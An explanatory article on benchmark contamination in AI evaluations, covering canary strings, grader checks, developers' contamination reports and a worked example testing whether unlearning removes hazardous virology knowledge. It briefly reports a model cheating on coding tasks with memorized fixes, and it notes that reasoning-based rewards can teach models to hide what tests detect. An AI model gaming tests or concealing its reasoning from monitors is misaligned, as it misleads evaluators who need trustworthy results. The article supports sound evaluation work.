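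Developers can also keep whole kinds of test out of training. According to its April risk update, Anthropic doesn't train against its audits or its monitoring of models in use. When an audit or the monitoring uncovers a problem, the company writes a small test that recreates it and uses this test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from the small test and from the audits and monitoring. If the problem then becomes rarer in the audits, the fix has probably worked beyond the small test. This protection weakens if the company repeats the process many times, since the audits influence each new round of training.

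### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that test makers put in their documents so that developers can filter those documents out of training data. Leech and colleagues recommend reusing the exact string from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests, because developers who already filter for it won't need a new rule. Canary strings are meant to prevent training on a page, unlike the random strings described earlier, which are meant to prove that it happened.

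Canary strings work only if every copy of the test carries the string and every developer filters for it. A filter that looks for the string will miss a paraphrase or a question copied without its header. It will also miss test questions that arrive as user prompts, if the developer trains on those. A model can also learn answers from training text written by another model that had trained on the test.

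*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes how these protections failed at Anthropic. Material from a public repository had affected early versions of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's staff added a canary string to the web pages, blocked the repository and set up a filter for text with a similar meaning. After 15 July, they found that later training data again contained a large amount of related material, partly because people had copied the whole repository before it contained any canary strings.

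In its April risk update, Anthropic said it used canary strings to exclude public alignment tests from its training data, and it judged the overall risk from contamination and overfitting to be low. In August, it published a Claude model's review of its latest risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review noted that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

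These failures show that the material got into the training data, but not how much it changed the models' behaviour. To measure that, Anthropic would need to compare the affected tests with new scenarios, or train two small models, one with the material and one without it.

Test makers should add the canary string before sharing the test outside the team. They should also keep a list of distinctive passages from the test so that a developer can search for copies that lack the string.

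### The grader and the reference

Before testing any model, the evaluator should run the known correct answers through the grader. The program that rejected about 30% of MATH's own solutions would have failed this check.

The grader should also reject answers known to be wrong. If another language model does the grading, as is common in tests of conduct, the evaluator needs to compare the grader's judgements with human judgements on a sample of answers. That sample should include some lies or harmful replies that are hard to spot.

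The evaluator next chooses a reference. If testing the same model on new questions is inconclusive, they can look for an existing model that never had the material, then consider training a small matched pair of models, one with the material and one without. Full retraining is worthwhile only if the decision depends on how much a particular large model gained from the leak.

### Responding to a suspicious score

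The threshold for an investigation should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a leak could lead a developer to release a dishonest model, an evaluator might investigate any gap that chance would produce less than 10% of the time. For a routine coding benchmark, a 1% threshold may be enough. The plan should also name an investigator who can search the training data, did not build the model or the test, and will finish before the release decision.

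If the investigator finds a leak, the evaluator can discard the score, correct it, or report it with an estimate of the leak's effect. Anthropic made different choices for different benchmarks in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks.

Anthropic discarded the results of MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. Many of its images were in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites, and staff could not write enough new versions of similar difficulty.

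For CharXiv, which tests the reading of scientific charts, Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in its training data but kept the score. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions, and Anthropic concluded that memorization had probably contributed little to the original score. But since all three models improved, the rewriting may have made the questions easier, which would hide some contamination. Comparing the models' gains would help, because a model that had memorized many answers should gain less than the others.

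Anthropic removed suspect tasks from three versions of SWE-bench and scored models on the rest. A Claude model compared every solution with the official fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, Anthropic removed the task for all models. At one fairly strict setting, 8–15% of the tasks were removed, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained large at every setting, so Anthropic concluded that memory does not explain the improvement.

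That is good evidence about the improvement, but weaker evidence about the score itself, because the older models may have memorized some of the same fixes. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's audit found serious flaws. Many of those tasks may be passable despite their flaws, or the model may have had information that the task descriptions leave out. The best way to find out would be to read its solutions to those 82 tasks.

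For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the transcripts and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a site.

Other developers have also explicitly reported contamination, including in GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's Gemini, according to Leech and colleagues. But these reports have no standard format, even within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on contamination. An appendix lists the sites blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, and the coding results cover three versions of SWE-bench but not SWE-bench Verified. Readers can't easily tell whether contamination has become better or worse since April.

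### What outsiders can do

An evaluator without access to the training data can still write new questions, check whether the model recites old ones, and compare its answers with published solutions. The security company Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by reproducing a fix memorized in training. Memory could therefore account for at most 19 percentage points of the model's score on those tasks, and probably fewer.

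Outside testers also need to know which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and that Anthropic's system passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, so a difference from the baseline might only reflect a change of model. Some evaluators also withheld their private prompts from Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention policy.

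Some questions only the developer can answer. An evaluator should ask:

- When did each stage of training stop taking in new data, including the stages after pretraining?
- Does a search of all the training data, including text written by other models, find any of these passages from the test?
- Did anyone build a close copy of the test for training, or adjust the training in response to its scores? How often?
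- Could prompts from earlier evaluations have entered the training data?
- If the test relies on the model's written reasoning, did any training reward depend on that reasoning?

The last question matters because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what the test is meant to detect. Anthropic says it generally avoids such rewards, but a technical error gave the reward program access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes.

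The evaluator can check the developer's search by including a few passages that are almost certain to be in any large collection of web text. If the search doesn't find those, its failure to find the test is weak evidence that the test is absent. It also helps to have someone independent read the confidential evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that are missing from the public one.

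### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft describes these practices as preliminary and voluntary.

The International Network's guide builds on this draft. It advises evaluators to consider contamination when they choose a test, and to reduce the risk by keeping the questions or answers private. It also advises them to report uncertainty, keep full records, and scan transcripts for cheating. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to decide for themselves when a score is suspiciously high.

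The guide suggests checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores, to catch a faulty copy of the model. This check could mislead an evaluator who is looking for leaks. A match doesn't show that the score is free of leakage, because a leak would raise both results.

The guide also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result is internally valid if it is sound for the test itself, and externally valid if it carries over to real conditions. Leakage undermines both. Reproducing the result doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that has memorized the answers will get the same high score every time.

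### Private and public tests

Publishing a test makes it easier to reproduce and correct, but also easier to leak. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose makers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

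Private tests have their own weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the answer key for errors, and a company that sells both test results and consulting may favour its clients. AI tests are also harder to keep private than school exams, because a developer may record every question an evaluator sends to its model, while a student remembers a few at most.

Sculley and colleagues suggest treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model. They would give up exact reproducibility and replace fixed benchmarks with repeatable procedures for making new ones. Taken literally, the rule would limit a private test to one use. Few evaluators of dangerous skills could work this way, because they need scarce experts to write their questions. Also, a developer that receives a question won't necessarily train on it. The rule makes most sense when the developer keeps the prompts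 and the result will affect a release.

Alternatively, developers can submit their models to an evaluator that keeps the test data. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme in which it runs submitted models on data that the developers never receive. The first three tasks use image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test for dangerous skills or bad conduct. A similar arrangement for safety tests would keep the questions private, but developers would have to trust the evaluator with their models.

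For safety decisions, the best arrangement is probably to keep the questions private, publish the method, and let an independent reviewer see the questions. A smaller public set of equal difficulty would let others reproduce part of the work, and comparing a model's scores on the two sets would help detect leaks.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and says that unlearning has left the model with no more knowledge of hazardous virology than if it had never trained on the subject. The results below are invented.

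The evaluators first write down their plan. They will use models trained without the virology as the reference, and measure the excess before and after relearning, using the control-item correction. Two measurements give two chances of a false alarm, so they set the significance level at 2.5% for each instead of 5%. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right, and a score below 20% would also be suspicious.

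Biologists write 1,050 new questions. Of these, 400 test virology and 400 are controls on harmless biology. Another 200 virology questions are for relearning, and their answers don't help with the first 400. The last 50 are for adjusting prompts. The evaluators put a canary string in every file and run all the tests on their own computers.

They then run the 800 correct answers to the scored questions through the grader, which accepts 788. It rejects the other 12 because it can't read answers in brackets. After they fix this, the grader accepts all 800 correct answers and rejects 800 deliberately wrong ones.

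Next, the evaluators need a reference model. Retraining the 13-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens without the virology would take about 260,000 chip-hours at the rate of the DatedGPT models. They instead ask the developer to train six models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, which takes about 12,000 chip-hours in total. Five of them train on other scientific text in place of the virology. The sixth trains on the virology and then goes through the developer's unlearning procedure.

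To check the filtered training text, biologists read 2,000 randomly chosen documents and find relevant virology in three. Documents the filter missed might raise the baseline slightly.

The evaluators score the five filtered models first. Each model's corrected score is its virology score minus its control score. These have a standard deviation of 1.84 points before relearning and 2.1 points after. By the t-test for a single new model, the excess must be more than 5.6 points before relearning, or more than 6.4 points after, to trigger an investigation. Only then do they test the unlearned model. The results, in per cent, are:

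| Model | Virology, before | Controls, before | Virology, after relearning | Controls, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered (average of five) | 32.9 | 47.4 | 35.1 | 47.6 |
| Unlearned | 33.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| The same model without unlearning | 46.0 | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.8 |

Before relearning, the corrected excess is (33.5 − 32.9) − (45.0 − 47.4), or 3.0 points, which is below the threshold. After relearning, it is (43.0 − 35.1) − (45.5 − 47.6), or 10.0 points. A filtered model would show an excess that large about 6 times in 1,000. Without unlearning, the excess after relearning would have been 12.2 points, so about four-fifths of the advantage came back.

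The investigator is a member of the developer's data team who did not work on the unlearning. One innocent explanation is that the unlearning procedure makes any model learn virology faster. To test this, the investigator puts a filtered model through the same unlearning and relearning. That model's corrected excess over the other filtered models is only 0.4 points.

The investigator also retrains the original unlearned model on encyclopedia articles with no virology. Its virology score rises from 33.5% to 39.5%, while the filtered models' average rises only from 32.9% to 33.1%. The articles could not have taught the answers, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

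Finally, the evaluators put the 13-billion-parameter model through the same relearning, and its virology score rises from 31% to 58%. They have no clean model of that size, so they can't say how much of the 58% comes from knowledge that survived.

With a leaked benchmark, the evaluators would now have to decide whether to discard or correct the score. Here the questions are sound and the excess is itself the finding, so they report it in full:

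> We tested the claim that the developer's unlearning procedure leaves a model with no more knowledge of hazardous virology than one that never trained on it. We compared an unlearned model with five models trained without virology, all with 1.3 billion parameters, on 400 private virology questions and 400 control questions. We fixed our measures and significance level in advance. The unlearned model's corrected excess was 3.0 points before relearning (threshold 5.6) and 10.0 points after it (threshold 6.4). The excess after relearning was about four-fifths of the excess we found without unlearning. A filtered model put through the same procedure showed almost no excess. We conclude that, at this size, the procedure suppressed most of the knowledge but did not remove it. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 58% of the virology questions correctly after relearning, but we had no clean model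 of that size and cannot say how much knowledge it retained. The developer trained the small models, and we checked a sample of 2,000 documents from the filtered data. We advise against counting this procedure as a safeguard when deciding whether to publish the weights.
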